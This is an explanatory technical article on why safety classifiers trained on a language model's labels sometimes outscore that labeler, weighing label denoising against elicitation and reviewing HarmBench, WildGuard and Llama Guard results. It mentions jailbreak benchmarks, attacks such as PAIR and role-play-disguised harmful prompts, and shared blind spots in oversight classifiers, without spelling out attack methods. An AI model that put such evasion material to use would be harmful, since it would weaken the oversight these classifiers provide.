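# Label Denoising and Latent-Capability Elicitation as Explanations for Moderation Classifiers That Beat Their Labelers

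## Classifiers trained on another model's safety labels, and the two explanations

A moderation classifier, or guard model, is a program that labels text as safe or unsafe, often with the category of harm. Companies use these classifiers to screen users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, and social platforms use them to screen posts. Developers traditionally trained them on examples labeled by people, but many now train them on labels from a large language model. The resulting classifier sometimes agrees with human judgments more often than the labeling model does, which is surprising because it was trained to reproduce that model's labels.

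There are two main explanations for why a classifier can outperform the model that labeled its training data. One is denoising, in which training on many labels may average out the labeling model's mistakes. The other is elicitation. The classifier may have already learned a concept of harm during pretraining, when a language model learns from huge amounts of ordinary text, and the labels only brought that concept out.

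From here on, the labeler is the language model whose safe/unsafe judgments serve as training labels, and the student is the classifier trained on those labels. Gold labels are human judgments, made without the labeler and used to score both models.

### From raw text to a scored student

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to train a classifier, in which staff curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a written policy. The classifier never sees the policy and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples share. Gathering the examples is slow and costly, and the classifier has to be retrained when the policy changes. Even trained annotators frequently disagree, as *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) points out. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) argued that a language model would label more consistently,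 cut the policy revision cycle from months to hours, and spare human moderators some of the strain of reading disturbing material.

The main reason not to deploy the labeler directly is that it is slow and expensive to run on every message. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) report that current open guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take several seconds per request on an ordinary processor. One of their student models answers in about 24 milliseconds.

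Their project follows the usual pipeline closely enough to serve as an example. They first collected roughly 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. They then removed any training prompt that duplicated an evaluation prompt, since a student could otherwise score well by memorizing the test. The mix of prompts also matters. Harmless prompts that look harmful teach a student to tell harmless from harmful, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that many synthetic safety datasets have too few of them.

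Next, the labeler judges each text under a written policy. Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. It reads a list of hazards along with the prompt and outputs a verdict and a hazard code. It labeled the whole collection in about eight hours. In OpenAI's version, policy experts refine the policy before the mass labeling. They label a small set themselves, compare GPT-4's labels with their own, and rewrite the ambiguous passages, repeating the process until they are satisfied with the quality.

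The next step is to fine-tune the student, which is usually a small pretrained model. For each text, the training program compares the student's output with the labeler's label and adjusts the student's weights to shrink the difference. Nothing in the data marks which labels are wrong, so the program treats mistaken labels the same way as correct ones.

Finally, developers score the labeler and the student on the same gold-labeled texts. The gold labels must not come from the labeler, because it would then get a perfect score by construction and no student could beat it. Cruz Filho and colleagues therefore did not use their labeler to assign the gold labels. Instead, they translated the categories of existing benchmarks into their own scheme. They did not measure how well the translated labels agree with independent human judgment, so the labels could still contain mistakes.

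### Precision, recall and F1

Cruz Filho and colleagues' evaluation set has 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. The labeler's verdicts fell out like this:

| | Labeler's verdict: unsafe | Labeler's verdict: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Gold label: unsafe** | 4,241 (true positives) | 1,520 (false negatives) |
| **Gold label: safe** | 29 (false positives) | 571 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful: 4,241 / (4,241 + 29) = 0.993. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the model flags: 4,241 / (4,241 + 1,520) = 0.736. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

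F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.846

The harmonic mean is close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model that flags everything or almost nothing cannot get a high F1, at least when harmful and harmless texts are roughly balanced.

The prompts here are unbalanced, with nine harmful ones for every harmless one. DistilBERT, a student with 66 million parameters, reaches an F1 of 0.865 on them, higher than the labeler's. It flags more of the harmful prompts than the labeler does, but it also wrongly flags 10.3% of the harmless ones, against 4.8% for the labeler. Because there are so few harmless prompts, these false alarms barely lower its F1. If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 13% for the labeler and 7% for DistilBERT, and the labeler would have the higher F1. Cruz Filho and colleagues rightly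 do not claim that their students are better overall.

### Random and systematic error

A random error here is a wrong label that cannot be predicted from the content of the text. Suppose a labeler judges the same borderline joke about strangling a roommate five times and returns "safe" four times and "unsafe" once. If the "unsafe" verdict is the one recorded, the joke enters the training set with a wrong label. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found this kind of inconsistency by repeatedly sending identical prompts to language models that judge whether an AI agent has behaved safely. Depending on the model, 0.7% to 6.8% of paired verdicts disagreed, even with the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the output, set to zero.

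Labels can also change with wording. A labeler might mark a question about mixing cleaning products "safe" in one phrasing and "unsafe" in another that means the same. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that even state-of-the-art guard models frequently change their verdicts in this way. The labeler may give the same wrong verdict on a phrasing every time, but if there is no pattern to which phrasings it gets wrong, the errors are spread through the training set as if at random.

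A systematic error is a wrong label that recurs on texts of a recognizable kind. A typical example is a labeler that relies on keywords and marks "how do I kill a frozen process" and every similar question as violent. In practice, Cruz Filho and colleagues' labeler flagged personal information too rarely, so they used an override to add the correct category to all 1,711 prompts in a synthetic collection designed to contain such information.

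A lopsided error count can be a sign of systematic error. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini labeled 748 texts as hateful that human annotators had not, and made the opposite mistake only 270 times. This imbalance isn't proof, because a labeler could also apply the hateful label too often at random. One would have to check whether the 748 texts have something in common.

In practice every labeler makes both sorts of error, and observers may classify the same error differently. If a labeler misreads one piece of regional slang, its mistakes look random to an engineer who doesn't know the slang. But the student can learn the mistake if it can pick up the pattern, and that is what matters for training.

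### Denoising and elicitation

Denoising means that the student fits what the labels have in common across similar texts, so that random errors cancel. Suppose a training set contains 100 differently worded requests for help in stalking an ex-partner, and the labeler marked 90 of them unsafe and, through slips, 10 safe. Nothing sets the 10 apart, so the simplest rule that fits the data is to mark all 100 unsafe. If training stops before the student memorizes the exceptions, a student that adopts this rule does better on such requests than its labeler did. But if the labeler has a blind spot and marks 90 out of 100 harmless questions about killing computer processes as unsafe, the student learns to flag all 100 and does worse than the labeler. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in scientific datasets, where independent mistakes get outvoted but a repeated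 mistake can become the majority. In *CHSM8* (2026), which provides an example from chess, a small labeling model matched its teacher's labels better than a second sample from the teacher did, but still copied the teacher's error rate.

Elicitation means that the student learns from the labels which concept is wanted, then applies what it learned about that concept in pretraining. A student pretrained on a lot of text about computers may already have an internal representation that separates requests to hurt people from requests about software. Most of the labels agree with that representation, so training can fit most of the data by connecting it to the word "unsafe", which is easier than building a new rule such as "harmful, or contains the word kill". A student that learns this connection will classify the question about killing a frozen process as safe, even though the labels it trained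 on mark such questions as unsafe.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed this idea for strong models trained by weaker ones, where the supervisor's job is "to elicit what the strong model already knows". They also stated the alternative, that the student imitates its supervisor, mistakes included, because it is trained to do so. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) later showed in a simplified mathematical model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its supervisor and draw the hard ones from its own pretraining.

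In moderation, the student is often much smaller than the labeler. But elicitation doesn't require the student to be better overall, only to get some things right that the labeler gets wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) calls this complementary knowledge, and uses it to explain how a model with 60% accuracy, trained by a teacher with 70%, could reach 75%. It is unclear whether a half-billion-parameter student has much to add to a labeler sixteen times its size, and this probably varies by type of harm.

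A cook with ten smudged photocopies of a recipe can restore the text by comparing them. If the original mistakenly calls for a cup of salt, all ten copies will contain the same error, but a cook who has made the dish before will know to use a teaspoon.

### What depends on the answer

Suppose a team's student classifier has beaten its labeler, and the team wants to improve it further. If denoising produced the gain, more labels from the same labeler will help until the student reproduces the labeler's usual verdict everywhere. Buying more labels after that wastes money, because averaging does not remove the labeler's systematic errors. The team then needs a better labeler, a clearer policy, or human labels for the cases the labeler consistently gets wrong.

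If elicitation produced the gain, the student may also correct some systematic errors, and a modest number of labels may be enough to elicit the right concept. But the result then depends on what that particular model learned in pretraining, and the advantage may vanish if a cheaper base model is trained on the same labels. The elicited concept may also be the wrong one. OpenAI gives the example of a video-game forum that wants a policy for posts discussing cheating in the game. A general concept of harm learned from internet text will not match that policy, so a student that followed its own concept over its labels would be overriding correct labels.

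Which explanation is correct also matters for oversight. A team might use a student that outscores its labeler as a second opinion and send human reviewers the texts on which the two disagree. Under denoising, reviewers would mostly find the labeler's occasional mistakes. They would miss the blind spots the two models share, because the models agree on those texts. Under elicitation, the disagreements could lead reviewers to the labeler's blind spots.

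### Performance gap recovered

Researchers judge the size of a gain by comparing it with the gain that was available. Burns and colleagues introduced a measure for this called performance gap recovered (PGR). Besides the labeler and the student, PGR requires a gold-trained student, which is the same student model trained on gold labels instead of the labeler's.

PGR = (student score − labeler score) / (gold-trained student score − labeler score)

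If the labeler gets 800 of 1,000 gold-labeled texts right, the student 840 and the gold-trained student 900, then PGR = (0.84 − 0.80) / (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.4. The student has recovered 40% of the gap between its labeler's accuracy and the accuracy it could have reached with human labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student only matches its labeler, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if people had labeled its training data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that on a task of predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the best of four established methods reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week of tuning by hand, and a method found by AI agents reached 0.97.

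The ratio is unreliable when its denominator is small. If the gold-trained student in the example had classified only 810 texts correctly, the same 40-text gain would give a PGR of 4. With a small student and a strong labeler, the gold-trained student may even score below the labeler, which makes the ratio meaningless. Computing PGR also requires a second set of gold labels, separate from the scoring set and large enough to train on.

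PGR measures the size of a gain but not its cause. In the example, the student got 40 more texts right than its labeler. Those could be texts where the labeler made random mistakes that training averaged out, or questions about frozen processes that the labeler would get wrong every time.

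## Checking that the student really outscored its labeler

Some students appear to beat their labelers only because of how the comparison was run. The tester may have given the labeler a worse prompt than the one that produced the labels, tuned only the student, or used too few texts to show which was better. If the student did not win, neither denoising nor elicitation is needed to explain the result, and checking this takes much less work than telling those two explanations apart.

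### Scoring both models on the same terms

The student and its labeler should judge the same gold-labeled texts. Scores from separate papers often don't meet this condition, even on the same benchmark, because researchers test on samples to save money. For example, *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used 3,021 of the roughly 33,400 items in one public test set.

The same rule should also apply to both models when they give no usable verdict. Language models sometimes refuse to judge harmful text. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, found that Llama-3-70B often refused when given an existing judging prompt, and that the smaller Llama-3-8B often refused even with a prompt the researchers had written themselves. If the scoring script counts a refusal as "safe", such a labeler loses points whenever it refuses to judge harmful text, and a student that can only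 answer "safe" or "unsafe" improves its relative score without recognizing harm any better.

The gold labels and the labeler's instructions should follow the same written policy. If the annotators' policy allows general information about drugs but the labeler's prompt forbids the whole topic, the labeler is marked wrong whenever it follows its prompt and flags such information.

The comparison must also use the labeler that made the labels, with the same model version, prompt and settings. "GPT-4" is not specific enough. Developers may spend weeks refining a labeling prompt and then use a stock prompt from another paper for the comparison, in which case the student has beaten a different labeler. Cruz Filho and colleagues ran their labeler in a compressed 4-bit form and cut every prompt off at 512 tokens, so the uncompressed model reading whole prompts would also be a different labeler.

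Some comparisons leave out the labeler. LionGuard is a moderation classifier for Singaporean English, trained on labels from language models. Its developers compared it with commercial moderation tools, which is sensible for someone choosing a product but cannot show that LionGuard outscored the models that labeled its data.

The choice of decision threshold can also make the comparison unfair. Many students output a probability of harm, and the developer picks the value above which a text counts as unsafe. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but raises more false alarms. Choosing the threshold that maximizes the student's score on human-labeled data gives the student information about human judgments that the labeler never had. The comparison is fair if the developer tunes both models' thresholds on a separate set of gold labels or tunes neither. The developer can usually tune a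 labeler that answers in words too, if the probability it gave to the word "unsafe" is available.

A comparison can be unfair even when the threshold is left alone. Cruz Filho and colleagues used 0.5 for every model, but they trained their neural students with extra weight on the harmful categories, which makes a student flag more prompts. The labeler had no such weighting. When they removed the extra weight from one small network, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 49% to 26%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 17% to 9%. One remedy is to raise the student's threshold until its false-alarm rate equals the labeler's and compare how much harm each one catches. DistilBERT caught more harmful prompts than its labeler but raised more than twice as many false alarms, so its lead would shrink at equal false-alarm rates and might disappear.

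The labeler can influence the gold labels even if it didn't write them. Annotators who are shown its labels as suggestions will tend to agree with them. Researchers may also double-check only the items on which the labeler and the annotators disagreed. Every correction then raises the labeler's score, while the mistakes they share stay in the gold labels. Using the gold set to refine the labeling prompt favors the labeler, and using it to choose among several trained students favors the student. The simplest protection is to set aside some gold labels and not score any model on them until the end.

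### A paired significance test

Suppose both models have judged the same 1,000 texts, and the labeler got 800 right and the student 830. The totals alone don't show how often the models differed, so the tester should count the texts in four groups:

| | Labeler right | Labeler wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Student right** | 760 | 70 |
| **Student wrong** | 40 | 130 |

McNemar's test uses only the 110 texts on which exactly one model was right. If the models were equally accurate, each of these texts would be like a coin toss, and the student would win about 55 of them. It won 70. With b for the student's wins and c for the labeler's, the test statistic is

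χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 900 / 110 ≈ 8.2

This gives a p-value of about 0.004, or about 0.006 with an exact coin-toss calculation, so chance is a poor explanation for the student's lead. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about 1 to 5 percentage points, so the true lead could still be small.

A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of texts would give a p-value of about 0.08 and miss the difference, because it would ignore that both models were scored on the same easy and hard texts. But even a paired test can't detect the difference if the test set is tiny. With 100 texts and the same proportions, the student alone would be right on 7 texts and the labeler alone on 4. A gap at least that large, in either direction, happens by chance more than half the time.

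McNemar's test compares accuracy. To compare F1, the tester can use a paired bootstrap, which draws 1,000 texts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and subtracts the labeler's F1 on those texts from the student's. The tester repeats this several thousand times, and if the middle 95% of the differences lie above zero, the student's lead is significant. Both methods assume that the texts are independent. Rewordings of the same request are not, so the bootstrap should draw whole groups of rewordings. Training again with different random settings can also produce a better or worse student, so it is worth training several.

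### The HarmBench classifier

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier to decide whether an attack on a chatbot has succeeded. The classifier reads the chatbot's reply and a description of a harmful behavior, such as writing a program that secretly records keystrokes. It then judges whether the reply is a real attempt at that behavior.

The student was Llama 2 13B, a chat model. In each of 15 training rounds, Mazeika and colleagues collected 10,000 to 15,000 replies from a mix of chatbots and had GPT-4 label them. They added only the replies on which GPT-4 and the current student disagreed to the training pool, then retrained the student from its original weights on the whole pool. GPT-4's labels were probably wrong more often in the pool than overall, because the pool included every GPT-4 mistake that the student didn't share.

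They tested the result on about 600 replies with human labels. The table gives the share of replies on which each judge agreed with those labels. Each request for a contextual behavior comes with a passage of background text that it refers to.

| Judge | Standard behaviors | Contextual behaviors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 94.5% | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4 with the PAIR prompt | 89.8% | 85.5% | 88.4% |
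| GPTFuzz (a small fine-tuned classifier) | 77.4% | 71.5% | 75.4% |
| AdvBench (a search for refusal phrases) | 71.1% | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard | 68.4% | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| ChatGLM | 65.7% | 62.5% | 64.3% |

The percentages imply 41 mistakes for the student and 70 for GPT-4. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how many of these mistakes the two had in common, but we can still bound the p-value of McNemar's test. The test counts only mistakes that one model made and the other didn't, so the worst case for the student is that the two shared none. Even then, with b = 70 and c = 41, the p-value is about 0.006, so the student's lead over this version of GPT-4 is unlikely to be due to chance.

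This version of GPT-4 wasn't the labeler. It used a judging prompt that Patrick Chao and others had published in 2023 along with an attack called PAIR. To label the training data, Mazeika and colleagues wrote their own prompts, which included the instructions they had given their human annotators, and refined them on the human-labeled test set until GPT-4 agreed closely with the annotators. They give no score for GPT-4 with these labeling prompts. Their caption to the agreement table calls the student's performance "comparable to GPT-4", even though the student won by five points. The labeler may well have scored as high as the student or higher, so HarmBench does not establish that a student outscored its labeler.

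A second test in the same paper suggests that part of the gap came from differences in policy. Under the HarmBench rules, a harmful reply unrelated to the requested behavior does not count as a success. On such replies, the student was right 93.4% of the time and GPT-4 with the PAIR prompt was right 78.7% of the time. On random harmless paragraphs, which need no special rule, GPT-4 was right every time and the student 98% of the time.

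The student lost its lead on a different test set. Chao and colleagues compared judges on 300 exchanges with chatbots. Three experts labeled the 200 that came from attacks, and the other 100 came from XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions that look dangerous. GPT-4, again with the PAIR prompt, agreed with the gold labels on 90.3% of the exchanges, and the HarmBench classifier agreed on 78.3%. Most of the difference came from false alarms. The classifier wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless exchanges, compared with 10.0% for GPT-4. GPT-4's lead is significant by the same worst-case calculation as before (p ≈ 0.0002).

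The student's training data plausibly caused the false alarms. The HarmBench behaviors are all harmful, so during training the student only needed to check whether a reply did what the description said. A student that had learned this shortcut would flag a helpful answer to "how do I kill a Python process" because the answer does what the question asks. JailbreakBench may also have favored GPT-4 somewhat, since Chao is a lead author of both that benchmark and the PAIR prompt, and the experts' criteria for a successful attack were probably close to those in the prompt.

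Rao and colleagues also tested the HarmBench classifier, which scored below a later version of GPT-4 on four public test sets. On one of these, which appears to be the same set of HarmBench replies, the classifier's F1 was 84.3% and GPT-4's was 86.1%. A model that agrees with people on 93.2% of that set must have an F1 above 90%, so they must have run or scored the classifier differently. They may have given it the full attack prompt where it expected a short description of the behavior. If so, the change in input format lowered its score by more than its original lead.

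### WildGuard

WildGuard, the classifier that Rao and colleagues built, is a better candidate. It is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B and performs three tasks: it detects harmful prompts, detects harmful replies, and recognizes when a chatbot has refused a request. Rao and colleagues tested it against GPT-4 on public benchmarks and on their own human-labeled test set, WildGuardTest. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

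| Task and test set | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, average of five public benchmarks | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| Harmful prompts, WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 87.9 |
| Harmful prompts, WildGuardTest, disguised prompts only | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| Harmful prompts, WildGuardTest, plain prompts only | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| Harmful replies, average of four public benchmarks | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| Harmful replies, WildGuardTest | 75.4 | 77.3 |
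| Refusals, XSTest replies | 92.8 | 98.1 |
| Refusals, WildGuardTest | 88.6 | 92.4 |

WildGuard's clearest lead over GPT-4 is 3.9 points on disguised prompts, which hide a request in role-play or some other trick. It trails GPT-4 on plain prompts and on refusals, and scores close to it on harmful replies.

Rao and colleagues give no confidence intervals. WildGuardTest contains about 1,750 prompts. If both models caught a similar number of the harmful ones, an overall lead of one point means roughly 20 fewer mistakes out of almost 200. That difference would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two models made mostly the same mistakes. The lead on disguised prompts is larger but was measured on only about 800 prompts, so it also needs a paired test.

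WildGuard's comparison handles the choice of prompt better than HarmBench's. Rao and colleagues tried several prompts for GPT-4, including some with extra guidelines or step-by-step reasoning, and kept the one that scored best across their evaluations. They describe only one prompt for GPT-4's classification work, so they probably also used it to label the training data, although they don't say so. Choosing the prompt by its test results helped GPT-4, which makes WildGuard's wins more convincing.

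GPT-4 also had a small part in the gold labels. Three annotators judged each item of WildGuardTest, and the majority vote set its label. Rao and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on the test set and rechecked the items on which it disagreed with the annotators. Any corrections would have raised GPT-4's score, and WildGuard's too wherever it had copied GPT-4's answer, but they could not have given WildGuard a lead over GPT-4. Disagreement among the annotators is a bigger concern. Their agreement was only moderate on harmful prompts and harmful replies, so the gold label for a borderline item may depend on who judged it.

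The main complication is where the training labels came from. Of the 86,759 training items, GPT-4 labeled 35,642 pairs of prompts and replies and 9,491 prompts from existing collections, about 52% in total. When Rao and colleagues had people check 500 of GPT-4's labels, the majority of annotators agreed with 92% of its labels for harmful prompts, 82% for harmful replies and 95% for refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool, a separate classifier, labeled 1,888 prompts from real conversations.

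Most of the rest are 36,237 synthetic prompts without replies. Their labels seem to come from the way the prompts were made. For harmful prompts, for instance, Rao and colleagues asked GPT-4 for requests that a language model should refuse, and they could then add the results to the training set as harmful without having GPT-4 judge them.

This matters most for the disguised prompts, where WildGuard has its clearest lead. Rao and colleagues made them by taking plain prompts, already sorted into harmful and harmless, and rewriting them with tricks collected from real users. A disguised prompt could therefore inherit its label from the plain version, without anyone having to see through the disguise as GPT-4 must at test time. The student may have learned from better labels than GPT-4 could have given the disguised prompts. If so, neither denoising nor elicitation is needed to explain the lead.

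One of their experiments fits this account. When Rao and colleagues left out the synthetic disguised prompts, WildGuard's score on disguised prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1, below GPT-4's 81.6. But this removed both the prompts and their labels from training, so we can't tell which mattered. A cleaner experiment would keep the prompts, have GPT-4 label them without access to the plain versions, and retrain the student.

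### Students that trail their labelers

Many students score lower than their labelers. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the guard model Llama Guard 3-1B that Meta compressed to 440 megabytes so that it could run on a phone. This student learned partly from the outputs of the much larger Llama Guard 3-8B, though one passage of the paper names Llama Guard 2-8B instead. On Meta's internal English test set, the student reached an F1 of 0.904 and the larger model 0.939. The student also wrongly flagged 8.4% of the safe texts, against 4.0% for the larger model.

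The student had the lower F1 in eight of the nine languages tested. The exception is Italian, where its F1 and false-alarm rate are exactly the same as those of the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B, which may be a copying error in the table. Learning from the larger model raised the student's F1 by 1.3 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but that wasn't enough to catch up.

The same table includes GPT-4, which got an F1 of 0.805 in English with a prompt and no examples. The student, a smaller model, scored ten points higher, but GPT-4 wasn't its labeler, and the test followed a list of hazards that the student had trained on.

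Cruz Filho and colleagues' student models also trail their labeler on the benchmark's reference set of 1,176 prompts from a public safety standard. The models had to name the type of harm and were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for seven harm categories. The labeler scored 0.556, DistilBERT 0.500, and a student with half a billion parameters 0.503. A simple baseline that counts words and letter sequences scored 0.529, higher than both of these students.

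On 3,000 adversarial prompts the order changes, and DistilBERT scores 0.618 to the labeler's 0.588. Cruz Filho and colleagues call this a match because the confidence intervals overlap, from 0.594 to 0.641 for DistilBERT and from 0.566 to 0.610 for the labeler. That standard is stricter than necessary, because both models judged the same prompts and a paired test can find a significant difference even when two intervals overlap a little. But this set contains no harmless prompts, so a student loses little by flagging more, and DistilBERT's training pushed it to flag more.

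DistilBERT also might not do as well if it were trained again. Cruz Filho and colleagues give two scores on these adversarial prompts for one of their smaller networks, 0.502 and 0.534, possibly because they trained it twice. The difference between them is as large as DistilBERT's lead over the labeler.

### Learning the benchmark's conventions

Even if a student passes most of these checks, its lead may come from something other than denoising or elicitation. Every benchmark has conventions about what counts as harmful, and a model may learn them better from fine-tuning than from a prompt.

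In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) provide good evidence that this happens. They collected more than 7,000 human judgments of whether a chatbot had fulfilled or refused an unsafe request, and used them to train and test automatic judges. Models with about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on some of these judgments, reached over 80% agreement with people. This was comparable to much larger prompted models, and in some cases better than GPT-4o.

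These judges are students trained on annotators' gold labels rather than a language model's labels, so they had no model labeler's errors to average out and could learn the annotators' conventions directly. Some of those conventions are easy to get wrong. For example, a reply that begins with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this" but then gives the instructions counts as fulfillment, and one that begins with "Sure, here is my response" but contains nothing useful counts as a refusal.

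A student trained on a labeler's verdicts never sees the human judgments, so it would have to learn the benchmark's conventions some other way. The labeling prompt may include the annotators' instructions while the comparison prompt omits them, as in HarmBench. Developers may mix the labeler's labels with labels from people or from the way a text was made, as Cruz Filho and colleagues did deliberately with their override for personal information. They may also train several students and keep the one that scores best on the gold set. If none of this happened and the labeler used the same prompt for labeling and for the comparison, the benchmark's conventions are an unlikely explanation for the student's lead.

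When the history of the training data is unclear, the tester can give the labeler the annotators' full instructions and a few dozen gold-labeled examples, then score it again on the remaining texts. If the labeler catches up, the student's advantage probably came from familiarity with the annotators' conventions. If the student stays ahead, the tester should repeat the comparison on gold labels from a different team, with each model given the kind of input it was built for. The HarmBench classifier went from five points ahead of GPT-4 to twelve points behind when the test set changed, even though GPT-4 used the same judging prompt both times.

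## How a student can average out random label errors

If a student's lead remains after those checks, denoising is the simpler explanation, because it requires only that the student label similar texts alike. A short calculation shows how denoising works and where it stops working.

### What flipped labels teach the student

Suppose a labeler marks safe texts "unsafe" with probability r₀ and unsafe texts "safe" with probability r₁, whatever the text says. Some texts are borderline, so let η be the true chance that a text is unsafe, for instance the share of human annotators who would call it unsafe. An "unsafe" label can come from an unsafe text that the labeler got right or from a safe text that it got wrong:

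P("unsafe" label) = η(1 − r₁) + (1 − η)r₀ = r₀ + (1 − r₀ − r₁)η

With enough data, the usual training loss leads the student to predict this probability instead of η, so its scores are squeezed toward the middle. If both flip rates are 15%, a text that everyone considers unsafe gets a score of 0.85, and one that everyone considers safe gets 0.15. But the ranking of texts stays the same as long as r₀ + r₁ is below 1.

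A classifier normally flags a text when its score is above one half. Setting the formula equal to one half and solving for η gives the point at which the student starts flagging:

η* = (½ − r₀) / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

If both flip rates equal some r below one half, this is (½ − r) / (1 − 2r) = ½. The student then draws its boundary exactly where a student trained on gold labels would, though the errors make it less confident and it needs more data.

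Unequal flip rates move the student's decision boundary. The labeler that Cruz Filho and colleagues used missed 26.4% of the harmful prompts in their evaluation set and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. If those errors were random and the training labels had the same flip rates (r₁ = 0.264 and r₀ = 0.048), η* would be 0.66, and the student would flag a prompt only when about two thirds of annotators would. It would still catch blatant requests but miss many borderline ones. Lowering the student's threshold from 0.5 to r₀ + (1 − r₀ − r₁)/2, which is 0.39 here, would correct this. If r₁ were above one half, even the most blatant request would score below 0.5, and the student would call everything safe unless the threshold were lowered.

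Real labelers make more mistakes on some topics than on others, so the formula needs separate flip rates for each kind of text. In the earlier example, the labeler marked 90% of the harmless questions about killing computer processes as unsafe (r₀ = 0.9). If the labeler had marked only 30% of them as unsafe, the student would have learned a score of 0.3 and called them safe, even though the errors would still follow an obvious pattern. Denoising can therefore correct errors that follow a pattern, but it fails when most labels are wrong among texts that the student treats as alike.

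### A vote among similar texts

The formula assumes unlimited data. With only a few similar texts, luck matters too. Suppose the training set contains 15 differently worded requests for the same harmful thing, and the labeler gets each one wrong with a probability of 15%, independently of the others. A student that treats all 15 alike in effect adopts the majority label, which is wrong only if at least eight labels are wrong:

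P(majority wrong) = Σₖ₌₈¹⁵ C(15, k) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0006

That is about 0.06%, or one group in 1,600, compared with 15% for the labeler's individual verdicts.

Suppose instead that the labeler's errors come from misreading a slang word that appears in all 15 requests, so it gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. If it gets 15% of such groups wrong, the majority label is also wrong for 15% of groups, and adding more requests with the same word doesn't lower that rate. The last column of the table shows a mixture, in which the labeler gets 10% of groups entirely wrong and makes enough random errors in the rest to bring its total error rate to 15%.

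| Similar texts | Majority wrong, all errors random | Majority wrong, all errors shared | Majority wrong, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 15% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 15% | 10.1% |
| 15 | 0.06% | 15% | 10.0% |

With the mixture, nearly all of the improvement comes from the first five texts. When random errors are more common, it takes more texts to cancel them. At a 40% error rate, the majority label among 15 similar texts is still wrong 21% of the time, and it takes about 100 texts to bring that down to 2%.

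A neural network averages labels indirectly, by fitting a function that gives similar texts similar scores. Its internal representation determines which texts count as similar. If one dangerous question is worded much like 14 harmless ones, the network may score it as harmless even though it was correctly labeled dangerous. Developers can keep the student from memorizing wrong labels by stopping training early or by using regularization, which penalizes complicated fits.

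### Born-again networks

Student models were outperforming the models that trained them before anyone tried this in moderation. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier on human labels, then trained a second network of the same design, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the first network's outputs on the same images. In this method, called self-distillation, the first network is the teacher and the second is the student. The teacher's outputs are soft labels, which give a probability for every class ("90% trout, 8% shark") instead of a single answer.

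Furlanello and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the percentage of test images each network misclassified. The last two columns are controls.

| Network | Teacher | Student | Student, shuffled soft labels | Student, reweighted gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
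| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

The students improved on their teachers by about one point on average. On the easier CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, five of the eight students beat their teachers and three did slightly worse. Two small language models also improved on their teachers, but only when they trained on the original labels as well as the teacher's outputs.

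The controls were meant to show which part of the soft labels helped. In the shuffled version, the teacher's top answer kept its probability, but the remaining probabilities were shuffled among the other classes, so the student could no longer learn from them which classes look alike. This left a gain of about 0.4 points. In the reweighted version, the student trained on gold labels alone, with each image weighted in proportion to the teacher's confidence in its top answer. Furlanello and colleagues count this as an improvement for three networks out of four, but in their table it helped two, made no difference to one and hurt the largest.

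Even that small effect may have had little to do with the teacher's confidence. *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020) repeated the reweighting with the confidence values shuffled among images, then with random numbers instead. If confidence mattered, either change should have removed the benefit. The paper concludes that the teacher's confidence is not an effective component of distillation.

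Born-again networks are weak evidence for denoising. Their students had no pretraining, so elicitation can't explain the gains, but there were also very few wrong labels to average out. Furlanello and colleagues note that their teachers generally reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training images, so the teacher's top answer for each training image was the gold label. More than half of the gain depended on the probabilities the teacher gave to particular wrong classes. A safe/unsafe classifier has only one wrong class for any text, and a moderation student trained on bare verdicts gets no probabilities from its teacher.

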